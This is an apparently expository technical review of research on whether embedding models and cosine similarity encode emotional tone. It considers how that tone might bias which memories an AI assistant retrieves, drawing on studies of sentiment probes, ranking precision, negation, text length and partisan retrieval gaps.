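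Some developers also train their models on emotion directly. *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025), on an embedding model from the Korean company LG, lists datasets of emotion labels, IMDb film reviews and tweet sentiment among the model's training data. Contrastive training can use such a dataset by treating two texts with the same label as a match and texts with other labels as non-matches. This is almost the reverse of training on topics, because it trains the model to place two happy reviews of different films closer together than a happy and an unhappy review of the same film.

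Developers have a good reason to do this. As Baidya explains, the standard benchmarks for embedding models include classification tasks, which score embeddings with probes. Several of these tasks involve predicting sentiment or emotion in texts such as Amazon reviews, IMDb reviews and tweets, so a developer can rank higher by making feeling easy to predict. LG reports that it trained its model only on the training portions of these datasets, which keeps the test fair, and that other models use this kind of data too. LG's model isn't one of the twelve that Ciani and colleagues compared, so differences in emotional training data are only a possible explanation for the differences between those models.

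### Sad subjects or a sad tone?

A predictor could score well in most of these tests by detecting sad subjects, without detecting tone. Word ratings can't rule this out because people rate "funeral" as unpleasant for what it refers to, not because the word expresses anyone's feelings. Separating related words doesn't help, since a predictor that learns from words about illness and crime that bad things have low ratings may correctly apply this to words about death.

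For sentences, some simple algebra shows where the problem comes from. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of a part for its subject and a part for its tone. The difference between the average positive text and the average negative text is then

difference = (tone⁺ − tone⁻) + Σ (pₜ⁺ − pₜ⁻) × subjectₜ

where pₜ⁺ is the proportion of positive texts about subject t, and pₜ⁻ is the same proportion among negative texts. The second part disappears only if every subject is equally common in both groups (or if the differences happen to cancel out). If 2 percent of the positive texts and 20 percent of the negative ones are about death, the supposed direction of valence contains −0.18 times the embedding for death, and even an unemotional sentence about a funeral will score as negative.

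Kellogg noticed a version of this problem. A classifier trained on one of OpenAI's smaller models separated joyful Reddit comments from sad ones with 91 percent accuracy, but he points out that comparing "I aced my history exam" with a message about being laid off could pick up success and failure instead of joy and sadness. He suggests that more data helps to filter out such factors. That works for accidental differences between the groups, but it won't remove the difference between success and failure, because people write more joyful messages about their successes.

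Testing a direction on a different kind of text is a better control. Lyngbaek and colleagues computed a direction from Danish hymns, fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry, then used it to score Facebook posts. The scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, almost the same as the 0.68 for a direction computed from Facebook posts. On the literary texts, the correlation was 0.64 for the Facebook direction and 0.66 for the literary one. This is good evidence that the directions don't depend on narrow associations, such as one between negative ratings and the subjects of nineteenth-century hymns. But death, illness and loss are negative subjects in both hymns and Facebook posts, so a direction that detected bad events instead of emotional tone would transfer just as well.

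An earlier comparison with word lists has the same ambiguity. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, found that their embedding-based method correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of Plath's poetry, while the better of two word-list tools reached 0.49. Embeddings therefore contain more than the average pleasantness of the words. But the paper notes that literature often evokes feeling by describing objects and situations without naming the feeling. The embedding's advantage may therefore come from better representing what happens in a sentence, rather than the tone of the description.

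Film reviews come closer to separating emotional tone from subject matter, because the label depends on the reviewer's opinion, not the events in the film. A reviewer can love a film about a dying child and hate a comedy, so a probe that predicts the opinion must be using something other than how sad the plot is. But calling a film superb judges its quality, which isn't quite the same as expressing happiness, and a probe that detects praise may do worse on a sentence like "I walked home miserable."

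Of these studies, an informal experiment by Kellogg comes closest to using tone pairs. He had GPT-4o rewrite Reddit comments to express other emotions while keeping the meaning as similar as possible, then measured how far the embeddings of the different versions spread out around their average. They did spread out, but many of the rewrites just added a phrase such as "This makes me so mad!", and adding any words would have caused some of the movement. He would have needed rewrites that changed the wording but not the emotion to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of wording. He also measured only how far the embeddings moved, not whether anger moved different comments in the same direction. None of these studies trained a probe on tone pairs about some subjects and tested it on tone pairs about others.

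## How far cosine similarity reflects that tone

A memory search has no labelled examples to learn from and compares whole embeddings, so tone that a probe detects easily may still have little effect on the ranking. With all twelve models that Ciani and colleagues tested, nearest neighbours predicted the emotion in Reddit comments less well than a linear probe did, which suggests that comparing whole embeddings misses some of the tone.

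### Why an obvious difference can have a small effect

Take a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and scale every embedding to length 1. The average similarity between two groups of sentences is then the dot product of the groups' average embeddings, which we can call μ⁺ and μ⁻. Two sentences with the same label have an average similarity of ½(μ⁺·μ⁺ + μ⁻·μ⁻), and two with different labels have an average similarity of μ⁺·μ⁻. Subtracting the second from the first gives the Attribute Alignment Gap:

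gap = ½‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖²

For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, Naser Moghadasi measured a gap of 0.029 on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The two averages are therefore about 0.24 apart, compared with 1.41 for two embeddings at right angles.

A probe can classify sentences using only their positions along the line through the two averages, each 0.12 from the midpoint. If individual sentences scatter along this line with a standard deviation of 0.09 (an invented figure), a cut-off at the midpoint puts about 91 percent of them on the correct side, close to the actual probe's accuracy.

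On average, position along the line adds only about 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014 to the cosine when two sentences share a label, and subtracts the same amount when they don't. If tone were the only difference between the positive and negative reviews, this would correspond to a tone match of about 0.058.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, set out a more general version for political opinions. If a property occupies its own set of directions, at right angles to the rest, the difference between two candidates' scores for the same query splits exactly into two parts:

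s(q, a) − s(q, b) = difference due to the property + difference due to everything else

Cosine similarity gives tone the same weight as everything else in the embedding, including subject, wording and style. A memory whose tone is closer to the query's therefore ranks above another only if the other differences between the two memories are small enough or favour the same memory.

In Electra, an older language model, cosine similarity captured almost nothing of what two embeddings of the same sentence had in common. Nastase and Merlo computed one embedding by averaging over the words and the other from a special marker. The two had a cosine similarity near zero, yet probes did about equally well with either on tests of grammar and meaning. Electra's developers didn't train it for similarity search, though, so a retrieval model is unlikely to be this extreme.

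### Results for current embedding models

Naser Moghadasi also tested how well cosine similarity groups sentences by sentiment, using eleven models from 2021 to 2026. For each SST-2 sentence, the test ranks all the others by cosine similarity. At each result with the same label as the query, it calculates the proportion of results so far that share that label, then averages these proportions. The average over all queries is the mean average precision (MAP). A random order would score about 50 percent. The table shows seven of the models, one of them in two settings.

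| Model | Year | Probe accuracy (%) | Gap in cosine | MAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4 | 0.015 | 54.8 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7 | 0.023 | 72.2 |
| mxbai-large | 2024 | 87.0 | 0.064 | 73.0 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2 | 0.005 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 91.3 | 0.029 | 64.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8 | 0.034 | 73.6 |
| Jina-v5-small, retrieval setting | 2026 | 86.2 | 0.039 | 63.2 |
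| Jina-v5-small, classification setting | 2026 | 83.9 | 0.043 | 73.8 |

Arctic's ranking is barely better than random, even though a probe classifies 82 percent of its embeddings correctly. Qwen3-4B has the best probe accuracy but a lower MAP than E5-large, which is three years older, so newer and larger models don't reliably rank by sentiment better. Their embeddings can still contain usable sentiment information. When Naser Moghadasi trained a small network on sentiment labels and applied it to the unchanged Qwen3-4B embeddings, MAP rose to 90.3 percent.

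The size of a gap means little by itself, because a gap of 0.03 can be negligible in a model whose similarity scores vary widely and important in one whose scores lie close together. E5-large has a gap of 0.023 and mxbai-large one of 0.064, but their MAP scores are within a point of each other. Switching Jina's model to its classification setting raised MAP by more than ten points, while the gap hardly changed and the probe did slightly worse. Naser Moghadasi describes the unmodified models as effectively blind to sentiment because their gaps are so small, but the MAP scores don't really support such a strong conclusion.

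MAP also covers the whole ranking, while a memory search returns only the top few results. In *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, Jørgensen and Breitung (2025) looked at the 16 nearest neighbours of each SST-2 test sentence, in a pool five times the size of the test set. They calculated the share of neighbours with the same sentiment as the query, weighting the first neighbour sixteen times as heavily as the last. Before any sentiment training, the share was 63.0 percent for MiniLM, 77.8 percent for GTE-small, 80.4 percent for GTE-base and 81.5 percent for E5-small.

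MiniLM appears in both studies and does noticeably better at the top of the ranking than over the whole of it, though the two pools differ. This makes sense, since the closest neighbours of a complaint about bad jokes will often be other complaints about bad jokes. A search can therefore return mostly matching sentiment even when the average gap is small. The standard deviation between queries was more than 20 percentage points for every model, so some queries must have returned many sentences of the opposite sentiment.

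These percentages would probably be lower for chat messages. A review sentence often contains little besides a judgement, and one of Jørgensen and Breitung's examples is just "Good vibes". A message about an interview usually contains facts too, and these also affect which messages are its nearest neighbours.

### Larger losses inside chat models

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between probes and cosine similarity in chat models. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, they had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters play 30 invented characters, which differed in emotion, formality, expertise and field of interest. Each conversation ran for 15 replies. Just before each reply, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, the list of internal numbers from which it would produce the next word. They then tried to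 identify the character from those numbers.

They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that, for a given character, a predictor scores a state that belongs to the character higher than one that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Linear probe | Ten nearest neighbours by cosine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.18 |
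| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.23 |

For Qwen and Mistral, the nearest neighbours were only slightly better than guessing. Sun and colleagues then calculated cosine similarity using only ten directions that a probe had identified as useful, which raised Llama's result to 0.909. With the ten directions in which the hidden states varied most, the result was 0.749. The character therefore had a clear effect on the hidden states, but mostly in directions that account for little of their variation. Naser Moghadasi found the same kind of dilution for sentiment.

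The difference between the methods was again about 0.18 to 0.23 when the task was to identify only the character's emotion from five possibilities. It was only 0.029 to 0.091 for the sentiment of single film-review sentences, also with five categories. Unlike the review sentences, the conversations were long and covered several subjects. Hidden states from the same conversation also resembled one another, and there were about nine times as many hidden states as sentences. When Sun and colleagues cut the conversation data to a similar size, the probes became less accurate, so sample size may explain some of the contrast between the two tests.

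The loss may still be smaller for single sentences, because a sentence from a review has little besides its sentiment to determine its neighbours, while a long conversation has much more. By the same reasoning, a memory that stores a whole session might match on tone less well than one that stores a single message, but this would need testing on retrieval embeddings.

None of these figures can predict how a memory search will behave. Retrieval embeddings are trained so that a high cosine means a good match, but a chat model's hidden states are trained to produce the next word. The emotions also belonged to the characters the models were playing, rather than to users.

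The small loss for film-review sentences seems to conflict with Naser Moghadasi's results, since both studies used versions of the same collection. Part of the explanation is that Sun and colleagues predicted each sentence's label from the majority of its neighbours. If each of nine neighbours had an independent 65 percent chance of sharing the sentence's label, the majority would be right 83 percent of the time. Real neighbours aren't independent, but using the majority still hides many mismatches. A memory search puts the neighbours in the prompt, including the mismatched ones.

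### What training on sentiment can change

Earlier, in *SentiCSE*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether cosine similarity reflects shared sentiment. They took pairs of sentences from reviews, labelled each pair 1 if both sentences were positive or both negative and 0 otherwise, and calculated the rank correlation between these labels and the cosine similarities. "The food is delicious" and "The atmosphere of the restaurant is good" would be labelled 1, although they are about different things.

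The rank correlation here cannot reach the usual maximum of 1. The labels have only two values, so all the matching pairs tie with each other, while their cosines are nearly all different. If a proportion p of the pairs match, the highest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is about 0.87 when half the pairs match.

SimCSE, a widely used method for training sentence embeddings, had an average correlation of 0.18 or 0.19 across five review collections, depending on the underlying language model. That is about a fifth of the maximum for balanced pairs. Kim and colleagues trained their own models to place sentences with the same sentiment close together, and these averaged 0.62 and 0.71. They trained on only about 8,000 film-review sentences, yet the better model had a correlation of 0.82 on Yelp reviews, close to the maximum.

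These models are old by current standards, but the comparison shows that the same underlying language model can produce cosines that depend mostly on sentiment or only slightly on it, depending on how it is trained. A result for one embedding model may therefore not hold for its next version, especially if the developer adds emotion labels to the training data.

### Wording, negation and length

In ordinary text, people who agree with each other often use similar words, so a search can seem to match on opinion when it is matching on wording. Blair and colleagues tested this with political statements that people had written and voted on. They compared a participant's own statement with two others. The one the participant preferred had the higher cosine similarity to their own in 58 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model.

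GPT-4o then wrote 875 harder examples, each with a statement that reversed the original opinion but kept most of its wording, and a paraphrase that kept the opinion. The results fell to 48.3 percent for Sentence T5-XL, 26.7 percent for E5-large, 8.2 percent for MPNet and 6.3 percent for BGE-large. In one example, a statement that something "should be legal" had a similarity of 0.87 to a version that said "illegal", but only 0.82 to a paraphrase of the original opinion.

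The same could easily happen with feelings, although these examples were about opinions and were deliberately difficult. If a user writes "I walked home miserable", a stored message that says "I walked home delighted" may well score higher than one that says "Gutted, cried all evening". A real message history doesn't prevent this, since the same person wrote all of it and probably reuses phrases in good moods and bad.

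Negation causes similar trouble. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared each sentence with a close paraphrase and with a negated version. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", BGE-large gave the negated version a similarity of 0.94 to the original and the paraphrase 0.89. But over the whole test, eight general-purpose models scored the paraphrase higher than the negated version 77 percent of the time on average.

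The eight models did worse on a harder test that combined negation with words of opposite meaning. They averaged 59 percent at picking the correct paraphrase out of three, where guessing would give 33 percent. A larger model based on Qwen2 reached 82 percent, so the problem is less serious in some models. Cao raised the eight models' average to 74 percent by giving some of the numbers in each embedding more weight, using weights learned from 200 examples. As with sentiment, the embeddings contained information that ordinary cosine similarity underused.

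Users often express feelings through negation. "I'm not scared about tomorrow" could have a high similarity to earlier messages about being scared, because nearly all the words match. A calm message would then retrieve frightened ones, which counts against matching on feeling under the definition of tone match. Most tone pairs replace one feeling with another instead of negating it, so we can't use Cao's results to estimate how large an effect those pairs would have.

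A text's length can affect cosine similarity more than its attitude does. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage worldwide, describes a small test in an undated blog post. It used Google's Vertex embeddings to rank 14 passages about inflation, once from most to least positive and once from most to least negative. Half described benefits and half described harms. Eight were between 1,677 and 2,378 characters long, and the other six were between 214 and 320.

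The post concludes that the second ranking was effectively random. A passage about the benefits of inflation ranked first, and the three short passages about its harms ranked last. A conventional sentiment classifier from Google, by contrast, separated the two groups perfectly.

The published scores show more of a pattern than the rankings do. On average, the positive passages scored about 0.054 higher than the negative ones for the positive query and about 0.017 higher for the negative query. The difference between those leads, roughly 0.04, is the effect of matching the query's tone. Their average, also roughly 0.04, is an overall skew towards positive passages, which explains why they did well in both rankings.

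Length had a much larger effect than either. On average, the long passages scored about 0.10 higher than the short ones for the positive query and about 0.14 higher for the negative one. Each group had the same number of long passages, so length doesn't explain the tone match, but it largely determined the order. Longer passages may score higher because they cover more of what the query is about, rather than because they are long. One set of 14 passages and two queries is too little to tell which, and calm descriptions of benefits and harms are only loosely comparable to a user's moods. Still, a history that mixes short complaints with long accounts could produce similar rankings, so the texts in a tone pair should have the same length.

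### How close together the scores lie

In practice, a model's cosine similarity scores cover only part of the possible range from −1 to 1. Cao tested sentence pairs that human judges had rated as almost completely dissimilar. Most of the models scored these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 models scored them between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.7 may therefore indicate close similarity in one model and almost none in another.

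A narrow range of scores doesn't harm a ranking, because a search needs only their order to pick the top-k. The narrow range would affect a system that discards memories below a fixed minimum score, such as the AI companion described earlier, since the same minimum could exclude half the history with one model and nothing with another. It also explains how E5-large could have a small cosine gap but a fairly good MAP.

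In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) compared free-text survey answers with five reference answers, one for each point on a rating scale. For satisfaction, the lowest began "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time" and the highest began "Excellent. Everything was smooth, fast, and easy". Although the reference answers ranged between opposite attitudes to the same subject, a free-text answer's highest and lowest cosine similarities to them typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10.

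Vera Pichardo describes 0.05 to 0.10 as the range for related texts, even when they express opposite sentiments. But this figure is the difference between the highest and lowest of five scores, which may not belong to the most positive and most negative model answers. The difference between those two answers' scores can't be larger than this and will sometimes be smaller. The model answers also describe different events, such as things going smoothly or nothing working, so they differ in more than tone. For both reasons, 0.05 to 0.10 is better treated as a generous estimate of the effect of tone than as a measurement of it.

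Both the wording of the texts and the embedding settings can change the span. Formal model answers, such as "I am very dissatisfied", gave a span of about 0.05, and emotional everyday language widened it to about 0.09. Some embedding models have separate settings for queries and stored documents. Using both settings widened the span to about 0.15, so a tester should embed messages exactly as the assistant does.

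Adding the survey question to every model answer made the method less accurate. The proportion of test answers it placed at the correct point on the scale fell from 82 to 65 percent in the first set of 17, and also fell in a larger set of 69. Vera Pichardo's explanation is that the shared text made the model answers more alike. Tone may similarly have less effect on cosine similarity when a memory contains a few words of feeling and several sentences of facts.

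The cosines distinguished the attitudes fairly well, even though they differed by only a few hundredths. The method stretched each set of five scores to run from 0 to 1. With a Voyage embedding model, it gave the correct point for 67 percent of the 69 answers and came within one point for 91 percent. With an OpenAI model, it gave the correct point for 77 percent.

### When tone changes the order

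Whether a few hundredths matter depends on the other memories competing for a place. Suppose the user writes, "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it", and the message's tone gives an unhappy memory a lead of 0.05 over an otherwise equally similar happy one. The table splits this lead by adding 0.025 to the unhappy memories and subtracting 0.025 from the happy one. All the figures are invented.

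| Memory | Score from content alone | Effect of tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April interview (happy) | 0.63 | −0.025 | 0.605 |
| June interview (unhappy) | 0.61 | +0.025 | 0.635 |
| Stomach bug (unhappy) | 0.45 | +0.025 | 0.475 |

On content alone, the April interview would score 0.02 higher than the June one. Tone favors June by more than that, so June ranks first and a search with k = 1 returns the unhappy memory. A tone difference of 0.029, the size of the gap that Naser Moghadasi measured for Qwen3-4B, would have been enough to reverse the order. If the user wrote "I feel great about it" instead and the effects of tone changed sign, April would score 0.655 and June 0.585.

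The stomach bug stays in third place. It is as unhappy as the June interview, but its content puts it 0.18 behind April, so even a 0.10 advantage from tone would leave it well short.

Tone can have a much stronger effect when many memories are about the same thing. For example, a search might cover 100 messages about one long job hunt, half happy and half unhappy, whose content scores are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 0.05 and tone puts the unhappy messages 0.05 ahead, about nine of the top ten will be unhappy on average, compared with five if tone had no effect. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the same lead produces only six or seven.

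The spread of scores within a subject therefore matters as much as the size of the tone match. Cao's ranges come from sentence pairs on many subjects, and the scores for messages about one person's job hunt would probably be much closer together. None of these studies measured that spread in a chat history, so we can't yet use the cosine differences they report to predict how many unhappy memories a distressed user would get back.

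## Whether the tone of a query changes which texts are retrieved

If similarity scores favor texts that match a query's tone, this affects the user only when it changes which texts are retrieved. A direct test would run a distressed and a cheerful version of the same query against the same stored texts and compare the tone of the results. A literature search found no published experiment that does this with emotional tone alone. The search covered work on emotion in search queries but not work specifically on chat memory, so such an experiment may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied writing style, political lean or formality.

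Researchers testing other things have already written queries that vary in tone but not in content. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, rewrote reasoning problems in emotional language without changing the quantities, and found that the accuracy of eighteen language models fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. To study when chat models refuse requests, *EmoRSS* (2026) put a calm or distressed preamble before the same request. The distressed versions scored 2.73 points higher on a five-point scale of perceived distress. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after an unchanged question. All three studies examined the models' answers, not search results. A tester could run the same queries through a retriever, but would also need stored texts in happy and unhappy versions.

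### When a query and a document share a style

*Writing Style Matters* (2024) comes closest to varying emotional tone. GPT-4o rewrote both Wikipedia passages and search queries in the same nine styles, including "energetic, motivational, and positive" and "expressive and emotive". For every query, nine embedding models and BM25 each ranked the original passage and its nine rewrites.

With the original queries, most of the recent models ranked the informal and emotive versions lowest. But when the query was full of slang and emojis, most models ranked the passage with slang and emojis highest. The same happened with a formal, technical style and with a friendly, empathetic style that used personal anecdotes. This pattern is consistent with tone matching, since changing the query alone changes which version of a text ranks highest.

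Three models didn't follow the pattern. Two always ranked the version in clear, simple language highest, and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct always ranked the original passage highest, which looks more like an overall bias toward one version than a match with the query's style. But the query's style still affected the lower ranks. For SFR-Embedding-2_R, one of the three, the paper's measure of how unevenly a model ranks the ten versions fell from 16.1 with the original queries to 7.2 with the emotive ones.

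None of the nine styles is sad, angry or frightened, so the experiment can't show whether distressed queries retrieve distressed texts. The emotive rewrites were also longer than the originals. Because GPT-4o wrote both the queries and the passages, it may have used the same stock phrases in both. The BM25 results support this. BM25 matches texts only on shared words, and its unevenness score rose from 1.1 with the original queries to 9.3 with the emotive ones.

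The test also made style unusually likely to affect the results, because the ten competing passages all had the same content. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested embeddings on 96 datasets of stylistic tasks, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author, and found that embeddings trained for meaning consistently did badly. The two findings are compatible if style has a small effect on the score. A small effect can decide the order of ten versions of one passage, but differences in subject would easily outweigh it in an assistant's memory, where few entries are likely to describe the same event.

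### Left and right queries about the same story

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by searching a large collection of separately written articles. Their experiment is the closest to the one we need, although they varied political lean rather than mood.

The collection came from AllSides, which groups news articles about the same story and labels each one left, right or centre. Tang and colleagues used only groups with equal numbers of left and right articles, about 17,000 articles in all. A retriever that ignored the asker's politics should therefore return about the same mix of left and right articles to left-leaning and right-leaning askers.

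They sampled 1,000 of these groups and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, identify the angles from which each group's centre article covered the story, such as economics, fairness or security. For each angle, the model wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might. For example, on the fairness of a proposal to raise the minimum wage to $10.10, the left query is about whether the rise would be a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right query is about whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. The two queries share an angle because if the left one were about fairness and the right one about costs, they would retrieve different articles for that reason. The model wrote 3,723 pairs in total, with median lengths of 138 characters for the left queries and 139 for the right.

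Tang and colleagues ran every query through five dense retrievers and BM25. They scored the lean of the top-k as

lean = (number of right articles − number of left articles) / k

which runs from −1, if every article is from the left, to 1, if every article is from the right. Centre articles count towards k but not towards either side. The result for each pair is the lean for the right query minus the lean for the left query. Any lean that the two sets of results share cancels out, just as an overall valence skew cancels out of the tone match. Replacing right and left with negative and positive turns this into a measure of valence.

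They hid the centre article that the queries came from and kept a pair only if both queries retrieved another article about the same story. This excluded searches that had missed the story. Between 1,416 and 2,663 pairs remained, depending on the retriever. The table shows the average gap for k = 10.

| Retriever | Gap in lean | Query pairs per swapped article | Gap after vocabulary control |
|---|---|---|---|
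| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 8.7 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 8.7 | 0.031 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 8.0 | 0.025 |
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 7.4 | 0.027 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 4.7 | 0.038 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 4.4 | 0.029 |

With every retriever, the results shifted towards the asker's side. All six gaps were statistically significant but small. Replacing one left article with a right one among ten results moves the score by 0.2, because one side loses 0.1 and the other gains 0.1. A gap of 0.045 is therefore equivalent to one such swap in every four or five query pairs, and a gap of 0.023 to one in every nine. These are net figures, so individual searches may have changed much more, in both directions.

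The result doesn't depend on the filter. When Tang and colleagues kept every pair, the gaps were larger for most retrievers. They also found the shift at every cut-off they tried, from 5 to 100 results.

These queries, though, differ in too many ways to meet the standard for tone pairs. The right-leaning query about the minimum wage mentions 500,000 lost jobs, and the left-leaning one mentions nearly a million people rising out of poverty. An article about job losses is a better match for the first query, whatever the article's politics, so some of the gap may come from such differences in facts. The April and June interview messages have the same flaw.

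### Questions from Reddit

Queries written by a language model to sound conservative or liberal may be caricatures, so Tang and colleagues also used real questions. They collected posts from two Reddit forums, one for questions to liberals and one for questions to conservatives. People of any persuasion can post in either forum, so the researchers had two language models separately classify each writer's politics from the body of the post. When the classifications matched, the researchers used the post's title as a query, which gave them 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative questions.

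Two language models then judged which of the top ten articles were relevant to each question, and the researchers calculated lean from the relevant articles alone. The results again shifted towards the asker's side with every retriever. The gaps ranged from 0.069 for Qwen3 to 0.195 for BM25, several times the gaps for the paired queries.

Most of that increase probably comes from how the score is calculated. Searches that returned any relevant articles typically returned only about two. With two articles, replacing a left-leaning one with a right-leaning one changes the score by 1, compared with 0.2 for ten articles. When Tang and colleagues counted all ten results, relevant or not, the dense retrievers' gaps were between 0.020 and 0.056, similar to those for the paired queries.

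The Reddit questions aren't paired, so conservatives and liberals may also have asked about different subjects. A conservative who asks about deportation will get articles about deportation, which may lean differently from articles about policing. The paired queries control for subject but, unlike the Reddit questions, are artificial. The results shifted in the same direction for both sets, which is better evidence than either set would provide alone.

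### Shared words or a shared attitude

People on the left and right use different words for the same things, so a retriever could return articles from the asker's side just by matching vocabulary. Tang and colleagues tried to remove this effect statistically. They scored every word by how much more often it appeared in right-leaning queries than in left-leaning ones, and added up the scores for each query. They then estimated the gap for a pair of queries with equal totals (last column of the table). OpenAI's gap fell from 0.045 to 0.029, but most of the others hardly changed, and all six remained statistically significant.

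The dense retrievers' remaining gap is weak evidence that they match on something besides words, because BM25 also kept a gap of 0.038. BM25 ranks only by words, so its whole gap must come from vocabulary, yet the control removed very little of it. This is probably because the control measures how partisan a query's words are in general, not whether those words occur in particular articles. If it misses most of the word matching in BM25, it may miss much of it in the dense retrievers too.

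The control had a clearer effect on the Reddit questions, where the analysis used the top 20 results without a relevance filter. The gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 fell to 0.007 and 0.015, which are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other three dense retrievers kept gaps of 0.022 to 0.036. BM25 had almost no gap even before the control, but very few of the articles it returned were relevant, and among those it had the largest gap of any retriever. Its small overall gap therefore may not mean that the dense retrievers found a political signal that word matching missed.

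Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the query embeddings of the four open models. The probes distinguished left-leaning queries from right-leaning ones with an F1 of about 85 percent. At most layers of most models, they also did better than probes that used only the model's initial numbers for each word, before any context, so the embeddings contain information about lean beyond the individual words. Tang and colleagues call this a prerequisite for a gap that goes beyond vocabulary, not proof of one. Probes can likewise detect emotion in embeddings whose cosine similarities hardly reflect it.

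Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *EmoRAG* that a query containing an emoticon could retrieve unrelated texts that contained the same emoticon. Different emoticons produced essentially no match, and common emojis had much less effect. If the retrievers had responded to the feeling, two emoticons with similar meanings should have matched at least partly. The effect therefore seems to come from the tokens themselves, particularly rare ones, rather than the feeling they express.

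### How much any rewording changes the results

Changing a query's tone also changes its wording, and rewording alone can change which texts appear in the top-k results. Several studies have measured how much rewording changes the results, usually by recall, the share of passages answering a question that the search finds.

Making a query more formal seems to have little effect on which texts are retrieved when the rewrite stays short. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make questions more formal, so that "when does the cannes film festival take place" became "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" They also added redundant text, ambiguity and typing errors to other copies of the questions. Of these changes, the formal tone affected retrieval least, for both dense retrievers and BM25.

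Making questions less formal hurt retrieval more than making them more formal. In *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a language model did this typically by adding a greeting or a remark about being curious. On one collection of web searches, the informal versions reduced recall in the top five by 40 percent of its original value with the dense retriever Contriever, and by about 16 percent with a newer model based on ModernBERT. They were almost 14 tokens longer on average, so the extra words may have done more harm than the informality. Polite rewrites added about seven tokens and reduced recall by only 6.5 percent over all the tests.

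These results matter for "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it", because "and I feel sick about it" is also an addition to a factual message. It could push a relevant memory out of the top-k without bringing an unhappy one in. Recall would fall by the same amount whatever the tone of the replacement, because it measures only whether the right passage was retrieved.

Cao and colleagues also translated questions into Afrikaans and back, which changes the wording without any intended change of meaning or tone. Average recall fell by almost 20 percent of its original value. Translation sometimes damaged names, which explains part of the loss, but rewording alone can still have a large effect. Tang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they measure whether the results move towards the asker's own side. Ordinary rewording will change some of the articles, but there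 is no reason for it to consistently move the results in that direction.

A distressed user could get results that are less relevant as well as more negative in tone. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues took 4,999 health questions written in mainstream American English and made three versions of each with features of African American Language. Every retriever ranked the doctor's original answer lower, on average, for these versions. Mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, fell by 0.023 to 0.051. Some of the artificial versions were garbled, which probably exaggerates the effect, but real questions from the two groups showed a gap in the same direction. The experiment didn't test distress, but someone who is very upset may type in fragments and make more mistakes, and a retriever might well handle those messages less accurately too.

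### From political lean to mood

At least some of the conditions that allow political lean to affect a search also exist for emotion. The embeddings have to contain the signal, and probes find both lean and emotion in them. Three of the dense retrievers that Tang and colleagues tested (Qwen3-8B, Nemotron and OpenAI's) were also among the twelve models in which Ciani and colleagues found emotional information. So it is reasonable to expect that a query's mood can have some effect on the results.

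We can't predict a model's result for mood from its result for lean, however. OpenAI's model had the largest gap for lean of the five dense retrievers, but in the comparison of emotion predictors it lost the most accuracy when nearest neighbours replaced the linear probe. Of the three models in both studies, Qwen3 had the smallest gap for lean but the most emotionally consistent neighbours.

The size of the change in the query also differs. The left and right versions of a query had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.85, depending on the retriever, which puts embeddings of length 1 between 0.55 and 0.75 apart. The two versions of the interview query differ by one word, and if their similarity is 0.95, as in the earlier example, they are only 0.32 apart. All else equal, the effect on the scores is proportional to this distance, so it would be roughly half as large for the interview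 query. Real messages may differ more, since someone who is miserable will often write a different message instead of just changing "great" to "sick".

#### First-person messages

The stored texts also differ. Tang and colleagues searched news articles, using up to 512 tokens of each, and most of an article consists of names, figures and events. A chat message may be fifteen words long, with three of them expressing a feeling. Tone could therefore affect a message's embedding more than political lean affects an article's.

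In a personal history, the person searching also wrote the memories. Their favourite phrases may make one worried message more similar to another, or make happy and unhappy messages more alike. News writers don't share the searcher's habits, so we can't tell from the political experiment which effect is stronger.

Dense retrievers also respond to features unrelated to mood or political lean. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared pairs of documents and found that retrievers scored documents higher when they were short, repeated the subject of the query, used its exact wording or mentioned the relevant fact early. People may well write differently when they are upset, such as in short bursts, so these features could strengthen or hide an effect of mood. Left-leaning and right-leaning news articles are less likely to differ in this way.

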